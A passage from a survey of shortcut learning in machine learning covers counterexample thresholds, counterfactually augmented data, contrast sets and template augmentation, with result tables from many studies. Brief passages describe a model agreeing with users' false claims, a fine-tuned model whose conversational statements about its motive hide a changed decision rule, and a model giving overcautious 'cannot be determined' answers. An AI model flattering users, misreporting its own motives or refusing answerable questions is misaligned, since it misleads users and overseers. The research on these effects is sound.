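Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of how these two quantities combine. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. A rule that costs L bits to describe, and leaves D extra bits per example for its errors and uncertainty, has a total cost of

L + N × D

for N training examples. A cue-based rule has a low L and a high D, while a rule based on the target has the reverse. With little data the cue-based rule is cheaper overall. The target becomes cheaper once N exceeds

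N* = (L_target − L_cue) / (D_cue − D_target).

Suppose the target rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue and makes no errors. If the cue is wrong in 1% of examples, whichever value it takes, relying on it adds about 0.08 bits per example, and the switch to the target rule comes at roughly 124,000 examples, including 1,240 counterexamples. If the cue is wrong in 10%, relying on it adds 0.47 bits per example, and the switch comes at about 21,000 examples, including 2,130 counterexamples. The total number of examples needed falls to about a sixth, but the number of counterexamples needed rises. If real networks follow the formula, a developer should look at the number of counterexamples as well as their share.

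Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with the digit's colour as the cue. Across these and related experiments, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976, although the networks switched gradually. More data did not always favour the target. When the images also carried small marks that predicted the labels better than the digits did, networks with enough data memorised the marks and relied less on the digits.

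The formula also applies to the two rules that tied in the previous section, judging claims everywhere and judging them only in the training template. D is the same for both, so the model should learn whichever rule has the shorter description given its starting point. If the model already tends to agree with users, that may be the template-only rule, because it leaves the habit unchanged everywhere else.

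A model that has learned the target may still give weight to the cue. *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes networks that had confidently learned the target but kept substantial weights on a strongly correlated cue. Retraining on more balanced data reduced those weights. The training algorithm also affects how much a network relies on the cue. On the same kind of artificial data, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) found that networks trained with the common optimiser Adam made more use of the target, while those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent relied heavily on the cue.

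### What pretraining changes

The networks in the number task had to learn both what a repeated number is and which feature mattered from the same examples. They also started with no representation of truth. A large pretrained model has been trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic and history, and may already represent whether a claim is true. If it does, counterexamples would only need to teach it when to use that representation.

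Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, examined this difference using grammar. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on 20 tasks where a grammatical feature and a surface feature both predicted the label. In one task, every sentence whose main verb ended in "-ing" also contained "the", and no other sentence did.

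The researchers replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with counterexamples of both types. They tested the models on sentences from different templates, in which the two features always conflicted. The table gives the share of counterexamples at which models began to favour grammar over the surface feature.

| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch incomplete even at 1% |
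| 10 million or 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | Partway through the switch with none |

On one task, the public RoBERTa needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000 to rely on an irregular past-tense verb instead of capitalisation, while the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100. The test sentences came from new templates, so the models had learned something broader than the wording of the training examples. With no counterexamples, the public version still relied on the surface feature much of the time.

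Most of the models, including many with little pretraining, could learn each feature when it alone predicted the label. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that models represent grammatical features long before they tend to rely on them over surface cues. This is compatible with the account by Lovering and colleagues, since a model may be able to learn a feature well and still need more examples for it than for the cue.

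Lovering and colleagues had shown only a correlation between how easily a feature can be extracted from a model and whether the model uses it. Yang and Park (2026) give more direct evidence that a model's starting representations affect what it learns, in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small models on statements about the relative positions of cities, varying only the starting weights and the order of the data. Each model then learned to estimate angles between cities from examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. Most models did well on new questions of this kind, but on questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50% across models.

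Yang and Park then changed the representations. Supplying the cities' true coordinates inside the network during training raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Copying a good model's internal representations into two poor ones raised their accuracy to 28% and 27%. Training the poor models to imitate the good model's outputs did not help. The experiment had no planted cue, so it shows that representations affect how far a learned task generalises, but not how many counterexamples would overcome a shortcut.

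*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) supports the same conclusion in larger language models, using 11 models and 70 kinds of fact. The models learned arbitrary labels in place of the usual answers, such as "zebra" for cities in Asia. They tended to extend the labels to new cases better when a linear classifier could more easily read the original fact from the model before fine-tuning. Within each model, the correlation across kinds of fact was between 0.87 and 0.92.

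### A version with large models

The closest recent counterpart to these experiments, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), uses models with up to 110 billion parameters. The models do an invented job, choosing crews for trading voyages. Before fine-tuning, some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All were then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

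When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time if it had read about the charter, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had read about profit. Replacing 164 of the training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive cut these figures to 13% and 46%. Large pretrained models can therefore respond strongly to a small share of examples that separate two rules. But the charter model endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its motive would not have revealed the change.

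Baines and colleagues also tested how much of the charter such examples teach. They fine-tuned models only on cases where the charter and profit disagreed and the charter's choice was correct. The cases covered only five of the charter's seven rules, and the models learned those five fully. On the other two, the largest model that had read the charter made the right choice 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had not. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The counterexamples taught the demonstrated rules much better than the principle of following the charter. But the charter was fictional, and the models had seen it only in the added documents. They have had far more practice with multiplication and historical dates, so a general rule of checking claims may be easier to learn.

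## Small edits by people, as training data and as tests

In the toy experiments, the researchers could name the target feature. Nobody can list everything that makes a film review favourable, but people can rewrite a favourable review as an unfavourable one, and the words they have to change are a good guide to what made it favourable. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowdworkers to make such edits for *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). Researchers use the term *counterfactually augmented data* for original examples combined with edited versions that have a different right answer.

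### How the editing worked

The workers edited 2,440 film reviews from IMDb, half of them favourable. They had to reverse each review's verdict, keep the text coherent and change only what was necessary. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put scornful quotation marks around words of praise. The researchers read every edited review and rejected about 2%. Each edit paid 65 cents and took roughly five minutes, much longer than a program takes to fill in a template.

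For language inference, workers wrote four edited versions of each original pair. They revised the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and revised the premise twice in the same way. For example, one premise describes an older man with glasses, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. A worker can change the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses", which follows from the premise, or to "The man wears bifocals", which might or might not be true.

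The premise edits make the giveaway words described earlier less useful. They don't change the hypothesis, so the same hypothesis appears in the data with three different labels, and its wording cannot determine the answer. A model that saw only hypotheses scored 60% on ordinary test pairs after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, and 44% after training on the same number of examples, some original and some edited.

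### Results on original and edited text

The table shows accuracy on film reviews for a linear classifier that looks only at which words occur, and for BERT.

| Training reviews | Linear, original test | Linear, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both, 3,400 in all | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
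| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The linear classifier trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had learned, among other things, to treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review and "romantic" as a sign of a positive one. Workers left those words in place when they reversed the verdict, so the combined data contains each horror review once with each verdict, and the word loses its weight in the classifier. With the training set held at 3,400 reviews, switching from original reviews to the combined data lowered BERT's score on original reviews by only 1.7 points and raised its score on edited ones by 9.

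Training on the edited data also improved accuracy on other kinds of text. With equal amounts of training data, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five kinds of model and these three sources, the edited data gave higher accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Results on language inference were more mixed. BERT trained on 8,300 examples scored 44.6% on pairs with an edited premise when the examples were all ordinary, and 64.6% when they included edited pairs. The gain on pairs with an edited hypothesis was smaller, from 66.1% to 69.6%, and accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by 4 points. Training on all 500,000 ordinary SNLI examples worked much less well than training with edited pairs on edited premises (54.3%), but better on edited hypotheses (74.3%).

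### Why editing the right words should help

A year later, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, proposed a mechanism. Suppose the label depends on a feature x₁, while x₂ merely shares a cause with x₁. A linear regression that observes x₁ exactly gives x₂ no weight, because x₂ adds nothing. But a real model never reads the relevant feature perfectly. Let it observe x₁ plus random noise with variance s. If every other coefficient and variance in the model is 1, the regression weights are

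w₁ = 3 / (3 + 2s) and w₂ = s / (3 + 2s).

With no noise, the weights on the target x₁ and the cue x₂ are 1 and 0. At s = 3, both are one third. The model relies on the cue because the target is noisy, which agrees with the finding by Lovering and colleagues that hard-to-extract targets need more counterexamples. In editing, people set x₁ each way for every value of x₂. The cue then has no link to the label, so its weight is zero however noisy x₁ is.

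This suggested a test. If the words that workers edited correspond to x₁, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a model rely more on cues and lower its accuracy most on text from other sources. Scrambling the words that workers left alone should lower accuracy there by less, or even raise it. For the linear classifier, scrambling all the edited words lowered accuracy by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Scrambling the unedited words lowered it by about 10 points on IMDb but raised it by 1.5 on Yelp. BERT fit the prediction less well. Its accuracy on Yelp fell by 31.4 points when the edited words were scrambled and by 13.6 when the unedited words were, so the unedited words also helped it somewhat.

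Kaushik and colleagues also tested whether the edits had to be made by people. They used four automatic rewriting systems of the time to reverse the sentiment of reviews. BERT models trained on the original reviews plus these rewrites scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews. Training on an equal number of ordinary reviews gave 80.0%, and training with human edits gave 83.3%. So the human edits contained something that the crude automatic rewrites lacked, though this does not show that the human edits contained everything a model needs.

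### Edited data against ordinary data

A developer with a fixed budget can pay for edits or for new examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared the two for language inference. They trained RoBERTa on one of three sets:

- the 1,700 original pairs that the workers had started from;
- those pairs and all their edited versions, 8,300 in total;
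- 8,300 ordinary pairs from SNLI.

Huang and colleagues then tested it on MultiNLI, whose premises, unlike SNLI's, are not image captions. Training on the 1,700 originals plus their edits gave better results than training on the originals alone, but no better than training on an ordinary set of equal size. Earlier work had found that workers take about as long to edit an example as to write a new one, so the researchers saw no obvious value in paying for edits under the usual procedures.

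The edited and ordinary data again gave similar results on most challenge sets. The exception was a set that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves the right answer unchanged but introduces a negation, one of the best-known cues in the task. The model trained on edited data did worse on this set than the one trained on ordinary data, and worse even than the one trained on the 1,700 originals, so adding counterexamples had made the model less robust to this cue.

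A partial explanation is that the edited set was less varied. It contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Four small variations on one sentence expose a model to less varied language than four new sentences do.

### What the editors leave alone

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a deeper problem, which is that models learn to ignore whatever the editors leave unchanged, including features that help determine the correct label. In their example, the premise describes a lady whose two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker can turn this into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". But if the workers always change the verb, the number appears equally often with each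 label, as "horror" did in the film reviews, and the model learns to ignore it.

Joshi and He work this out for a linear model with three groups of features: target features that the editors change, target features that they don't, and cues. Ordinary training puts weight on all three groups. Training on edits that change every target feature removes the weight on the cues, as intended, but training on incomplete edits also removes the weight on the unedited target features. They prove that the resulting model can be worse than one trained without any edits if the edited features carry too little of the useful information.

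Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this effect myopia and give a simple way to compare the two kinds of training. Let E, U and C be the squared weights that an ordinary model gives to the edited target features, the unedited ones and the cues. The similarity of each trained model to the ideal one, where 1 is a perfect match, is

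ordinary data: 1 / √(1 + C / (E + U))

edited data: 1 / √(1 + U / E)

Suppose the cues are as strong as all the target features together, so that C = 1 and E + U = 1. Ordinary data then gives a similarity of 0.71. Edits that cover 80% of the target (E = 0.8) raise it to 0.89, but edits that cover 30% lower it to 0.55. Edits help here only if they cover more than half of the target. Fan and colleagues suggest that this is why edits help more with film reviews, where the verdict depends on relatively few features, than with language inference.

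### The test across kinds of edit

Joshi and He tested the idea on the crowdworkers' own edits, which they sorted by type. The larger groups replaced single words, only inserted words, or replaced short phrases. Smaller groups changed a number or quantity word, changed a negation, or only deleted words. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs.

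| Accuracy (%) by type of test edit | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Trained on word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Trained on insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Trained on phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

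Models trained on word replacements or insertions beat the baseline by more than 4 points on their own type of edit, but mostly fell below it on the others. The model trained on insertions dropped 14 points on negations. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that includes much of what the other types do, generalized best to the other types. Some of these averages are rough because results varied by up to 5 points between runs.

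Results were better on a second dataset, BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Edited examples replaced only 683 of the 9,427 training examples. Training on word replacements improved accuracy on every type of edit tested, including by about 10 points on quantities and on insertions. Training on negations improved accuracy by 10 points on negations and 8 on insertions, but lowered it by about 2 points on word and phrase replacements. Training on one type of edit can therefore improve accuracy on others, at least when most of the training data is unedited.

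With the total held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as the edits covered more types. But collecting more edits from the same workers did not keep adding variety. Edited data beat an equal amount of ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, and above that ordinary data did better. Stronger pretraining also reduced the benefit of edits. BERT scored about the same with edits (60.2%) as without (59.7%), while RoBERTa scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without.

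Fan and colleagues disagree on this last point. In their comparison, edited data generally worked better than the same amount of original data. The only exception was a small network without pretraining on the inference task. The published comparisons therefore conflict for large pretrained models on language inference.

Joshi and He also traced the problem with negation to the workers' edits. The link between negation words and contradiction in SNLI was even stronger among the edited pairs. On MultiNLI pairs where the hypothesis has a negation but is not a contradiction, models trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary pairs. The competency-problems analysis predicts this result for a word that editors insert repeatedly. By the same reasoning, a developer who made true claims false only by changing numbers might get a model that detects wrong numbers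 but misses wrong names.

### Looser edits and machine-made edits

One response was to give up on minimal edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) used two versions of GPT-2, one tuned on favourable text and one on unfavourable text. To reverse a review, the version with the opposite leaning wrote a new sentence that had to reuse words for the original's subject matter, such as "film" and "source material". The new sentences differed from the originals in grammar and structure as well as in single words. As training data, they beat two earlier kinds of automatic minimal edit on most tests, though only about half of the 50 that were checked had really reversed the verdict. Rewrites made without this constraint did worse, so some resemblance to the original seems necessary.

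Adding more edits does not always improve accuracy. *CREST* (2023), another system for machine-made edits, reported that adding edits equal to 4% of the IMDb data improved accuracy on every outside test and beat human edits. When the edits reached 85% of the data, accuracy on the outside tests began to fall, though it rose again when every training example had an edited version.

Fan and colleagues changed the training method but not the data. They added a penalty that favours features which work equally well on the original and edited examples, since the original data still contains the target features that editors ignored. A second penalty trains the model to represent the two versions of a sentence alike, except where the differences affect its prediction. With human edits, these changes raised RoBERTa's accuracy on MultiNLI from 71.0% to 72.7%. With one set of machine edits to film reviews,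 they raised its average accuracy on outside tests from 81.6% to 87.5%.

Their error analysis includes an example of myopia. A critic wrote of one film that "it's predictable, but it jumps through the expected hoops with style". The model trained on original data was 99% sure this was praise, while the model trained on edits leaned slightly towards criticism, apparently because it weighed the individual words and missed the contrast marked by "but". Editors who change as little as possible seldom change the structure of a sentence, so their edits don't teach a model to attend to sentence structure.

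*DISCO*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), was the most ambitious attempt at variety. They blanked out one phrase of a premise at a time and had GPT-3 fill the gap so that a different label would apply. They then filtered out edits that relied on negation words or heavy word overlap, the two cues that human editors had made worse. They kept a remaining edit only if it made the new label much more probable according to a separate inference model, the teacher. Annotators judged that 83.1% of the surviving edits had the intended label, about the same as for human edits (82.6%), and the wording was far more varied than in the human edits.

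Smaller models trained with about 75,000 such examples scored on average 6 points higher on robustness tests and 2 points higher on text from other sources than models trained without them. They were also 10% more consistent between the two members of an edited pair. These results support the view that a lack of variety, rather than editing itself, limited the benefit of the earlier data. But if the teacher relies on a shortcut of its own, it will approve examples that fit the shortcut.

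### Large language models

As far as the published work shows, nobody has repeated the comparison by Huang and colleagues at the scale of current chat models. *COFFEQA* (2026) notes that counterfactual augmentation for fine-tuning large language models has received limited attention. The closest recent result is in *Macro* (2026), where Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter open model, wrote edited examples in several languages for two classification tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the gain. Edits from the new method added a little on both tasks, while edits from a simpler method lowered accuracy by 0.8% and 2.2%. Those tests used ordinary examples, so they measure how the edits affect normal performance, not whether the edits remove a shortcut. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers on edits written by a language model and tested them on edits written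 by people, and robustness generally improved on one of its datasets.

The method of training may matter as much as the examples. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) trained language models on a related skill, working out what a program would have done if something in it had been different. Models that learned by imitating a stronger model's answers improved on the kinds of program they had practised, but not on unfamiliar program structures or similar questions in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct result, improved on both the unfamiliar structures and the mathematics. The experiment had no planted cue, so it doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts. But it suggests that some of the narrow learning in the BERT-era studies may come from imitation, not the edits alone.

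### Contrast sets

Edits can also expose a shortcut without being used for training. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* that the people who build a dataset also edit some of its test examples. Each example and its close variants form a *contrast set*.

The editors are researchers who know what the dataset is meant to measure, usually its original authors, rather than crowdworkers. A valid variant differs from the original in a small but meaningful way that usually changes the right answer. It should keep the original's style and accidental cues, and test the same abilities without adding new difficulties. For a sentence about two similarly coloured dogs in a photograph, the editors changed "dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three", and "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored". They worked without checking a model's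 answers, so that the variants would not just target one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, writing a variant took one to three minutes.

The *consistency* score credits a model with a set only if it answers the original and every variant correctly. If C(x) is the set built around an example x, and f is the model, then x counts only when

f(x′) = y′ for every x′ in C(x) with right answer y′.

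A set built around the mathematics teacher's prompt shows how consistency differs from accuracy. She could believe that 17 times 6 is 112, that 17 times 6 is 102, that 16 times 7 is 112, or that 17 times 6 is not 112. Only the first belief is false, so a model that always agrees with her gets three of the four right. Over a hundred such sets, its accuracy is 75%, but its consistency is zero because it gets one answer wrong in every set.

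Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and ran a leading model of the time on each. The scores are accuracies or the nearest equivalent for the task.

| Dataset and task | Original test | Variants only | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
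| DROP, arithmetic about a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| NLVR2, sentences about photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| MATRES, order of events | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Quoref, who or what a word refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| UD English, sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| ROPES, applying a passage to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| MC-TACO, common sense about time | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

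The variants were not much harder for people. On the four datasets where the researchers tested one another, human scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2.

Consistency has to be lower than accuracy because a model has more chances to fail, so the gap should be compared with what random errors would produce. If errors fell at random among originals and variants, the accuracies in the table would give a consistency of about 27% on NLVR2, close to the 30% observed, and about 17% on BoolQ, far below the 59% observed. The BoolQ model's errors seem to be concentrated in some passages, with few in others, though this is a rough estimate from only 70 sets.

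The test of sentence structure checked whether a parser could tell which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser handled both versions correctly in only 17% of sets. It had mostly learned which of the two words tends to go with "with", and ignored the words after it. The same kind of parser scored 95.7% on a standard test of whole sentences, where such cases are rare.

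A contrast set can show that a model has the wrong rule near a given example, but it can't show that the model has the right one, because editors never write every possible variant. Gardner and colleagues stress this limit, which also applies to challenge sets.

### Recent models

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) applied the all-or-nothing score to models available in April 2026. It used 350 families, each with a simple logic question and four reformulations of it. The table gives results without extra reasoning effort, although o4-mini always reasons before it answers.

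| | Original question right (%) | All five versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 |

These came from templates, and most of the reformulations keep the right answer, so they are not contrast sets in the strict sense. The one that reverses the answer turns "Is the ground wet?" into "Is the ground not wet?", and models answered both versions correctly at least 92% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini failed mostly on double negatives and on rules stated backwards ("If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining"). Turning a question into the passive voice rarely changed any model's answer.

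More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4% but left GPT-5.4 at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 became much better at stacked negations, but new errors offset that gain. On 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some", it now wrongly replied that the answer could not be determined. Those errors reflect excessive caution rather than reliance on a surface cue, so a low consistency score alone is not evidence of a shortcut.

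An average can also hide changes in individual answers. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) made a series of edits to logic problems and found that accuracy barely moved, while individual answers flipped in both directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were stable on an easier set of puzzles but flipped on problems from law-school admission tests.

Language models now write some of the test edits. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes the only correct one. Gardner and colleagues had advised against automating such edits, because a program would usually need to be able to do the task already. Current models can do many of these tasks, but any mistakes they make when editing become errors in the test.

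### When one procedure makes both the training data and the test

Developers who pay for edited examples usually train on most of them and test on the rest. The test contains new sentences, but it has the same instructions, the same kinds of change and often the same editors as the training data. A high score could mean that the model judges the content, or that it has learned how these editors write.

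Howard and colleagues provide figures for comparing the two. The three RoBERTa models in the table were trained on the same number of sentences. The first model's training data contained no edits, the second's included the crowdworkers' edits, and the third's included the looser machine-made ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Original film reviews | Crowdworkers' edits | Expert contrast set | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
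|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 93.2 | 92.1 | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Crowdworkers' edits | 93.1 | 96.1 | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |
| Machine-made edits | 92.9 | 94.8 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |

Training on the crowdworkers' edits raised accuracy by 4 and 6 points on the two sets of edited film reviews, but by an average of only about 1 point on the three outside sources. When the researchers trained on more machine-made edits, accuracy kept rising on the contrast set but levelled off on Amazon reviews.

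The crowdworkers' edits have a recognisable style. Kaushik and colleagues worried that a model might detect edited text and treat it differently, so they trained BERT to tell original reviews from edited ones. It was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but on the inference pairs it did little or no better than guessing. In their main results, the linear classifier reached 91% on edited reviews after training on edited reviews, but only 80% on original reviews after training on the same number of originals. Edited reviews are easier to classify from their words alone, probably because workers who had to quickly reverse a verdict used "great", "best" and "bad".

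Two facts count against the view that the gains come from style alone. Researchers rather than crowdworkers wrote the contrast set, so what the model learned carried over to different editors, although both groups made small changes to reviews from the same website. Text from outside sources is also a weak test of whether a model has dropped a shortcut. Most Amazon reviews are ordinary text in which the old cues may still predict the correct label, so a model can drop a shortcut and improve very little on them.

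A better test uses examples edited so that the old cues fail, but with types of edit that do not appear in the training data. Joshi and He did this by testing each model on types of edit it had never seen. The same precaution applies to models that learn from edited pairs of answers how to score them. For the mathematics teacher, it would mean training on claims with altered numbers and testing on claims with altered names, dates and causes, written by somebody who had not seen the training prompts.

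## Training on template-made counterexamples in language inference

When examples come from templates, a researcher can leave a whole sentence type out of training and know exactly what is new in the test. McCoy and colleagues did this with HANS, a challenge set built from 30 templates in which every hypothesis reuses words from its premise. They first used the same templates to generate 30,000 sentence pairs that were not in HANS, and added them to MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. Before this, BERT had scored 16% or less on HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer. After the extra training, it scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on MNLI rose slightly, from 84.1% to 84.4%.

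BERT could have reached 100% by learning grammar or by memorising 30 templates. The researchers therefore repeated the training five times, each time leaving out six of the 30 sentence types, and tested BERT on the missing six. For the types in this table, the added data left out both the version where the hypothesis follows from the premise and the version where it doesn't. "Before" means training on MNLI alone.

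| Accuracy (%) on types left out of the added data | Does not follow: before → after | Follows: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase attached to a noun ("the judge behind the manager") | 25 → 97 | 100 → 100 |
| Relative clause ("the actors that danced") | 18 → 84 | 99 → 100 |
| Opening adverb ("probably", "certainly") | 8 → 84 | 100 → 96 |
| Clause reported by a verb ("said that", "remembered that") | 22 → 98 | 99 → 43 |
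| Clause after a linking word ("unless", "because") | 50 → 100 | 100 → 3 |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 0 → 17 | 100 → 97 |

BERT mostly judged the adverb sentences correctly, both when the adverb leaves the claim open ("Probably the artists saw the authors") and when it establishes the claim ("Certainly the lawyers advised the manager"). For the "unless" and "because" sentences, only the first column shows good results. A model that never accepts a clause after a linking word would score 100% on "unless" and 0% on "because", and BERT came close to that. It no longer accepted every clause in the premise, but it had not learned what the linking words mean.

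In one run, the added data included passive premises with hypotheses that don't follow from them, but none with hypotheses that do. After training on this data, BERT scored 0% on passive examples where the hypothesis does follow, which it had always got right before. McCoy and colleagues suggest that BERT had learned a new surface cue, treating any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

Across all the types left out of the added data, average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% when the hypothesis does not follow from the premise, and fell from 98% to 73% when it does. Overall accuracy on these types rose only from 55% to 64%, compared with 100% on types included in the added data.

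McCoy and colleagues also tested comparisons written by another group, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. The vocabulary and construction were both new. When the hypothesis reversed the comparison, and so did not follow from the premise, training on the full set of HANS-like pairs raised accuracy from 28% to 73% on short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% on long ones. The researchers suggest that the gain was smaller on long sentences probably because most HANS sentences are short.

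### A few hundred swapped sentences

McCoy and colleagues had attributed BERT's failures on HANS mostly to its training data, MNLI, rather than to a lack of grammatical knowledge. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) tested this explanation. If BERT has the grammatical knowledge but MNLI doesn't train it to use it, a few training examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on others.

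The researchers took sentences from MNLI and swapped the subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They paired each original with its swapped version and labelled the pair as not entailed. They then added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained 15 models with each set. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed at 84%.

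On HANS's own subject-object swaps, which use a different vocabulary, accuracy rose from 19% to 53% with 101 added pairs and to 100% with 405. The next table shows accuracy on sentence types absent from the added data, before and after training with 1,215 pairs. The last column averages the two kinds of item, so guessing gives 50%.

| Accuracy (%) | Does not follow | Follows | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
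| Phrase attached to a noun | 41 → 89 | 100 → 86 | 71 → 88 |
| Relative clause | 33 → 83 | 99 → 89 | 66 → 86 |
| Two nouns joined by "and" | 45 → 81 | 83 → 66 | 64 → 74 |
| Passive | 1 → 13 | 100 → 67 | 51 → 40 |
| All subsequence items | 5 → 23 | 99 → 85 | 52 → 54 |
| All constituent items | 13 → 18 | 99 → 97 | 56 → 58 |

Every added pair had the same label, so a model could improve in the first column just by answering "not entailed" more often when the words overlap. The losses in the second column suggest that this happened to some extent. But a general lean towards "no" could not have raised the averages for the first three types by 10 to 20 points. With at most 1,215 added examples of one construction, BERT became better at working out who did what to whom in several others. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented the relevant grammar but had not been using it for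 this task.

For passives, they draw the opposite conclusion, that BERT's pretraining may not have taught it the construction well enough. Training on 1,215 passive pairs did not help either. Accuracy on HANS passives where the hypothesis doesn't follow was 1%, lower than after training on swapped pairs. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned to attend to word order only when the word "by" is present. That could explain why passive pairs helped little with other constructions, but not why the model failed on HANS passives, which also contain "by".

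Adding pairs made by shuffling words at random, with random labels, brought no reliable improvement, so the grammar of the added pairs mattered. The swaps barely affected the model's use of the subsequence and constituent rules, although both are special cases of the overlap rule. The exception was one subsequence type, with sentences such as "The managers heard the secretary resigned", which does not establish that the managers heard the secretary. Accuracy on this type rose from 2% to 50%.

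### Inoculation with a few examples

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) turned this kind of training into a diagnostic method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*. They train an already trained model further on a few examples from a challenge set, then run both the challenge test and the original one. High scores on both suggest that the original training data lacked such examples. If neither score changes, the model itself probably cannot handle the challenge. A fall in the original score means that the two datasets conflict, perhaps because one contains giveaway patterns that the other lacks.

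Their experiments used models that were older than BERT or lacked its kind of pretraining. The first five rows below are tests of language inference, and the last is a test of reading comprehension.

| Challenge | What changes in the example | Gap between original and challenge scores | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stayed high |
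| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | Over 90% closed with 100 examples | Stayed high |
| Spelling | A misspelt word | Little change | Unchanged |
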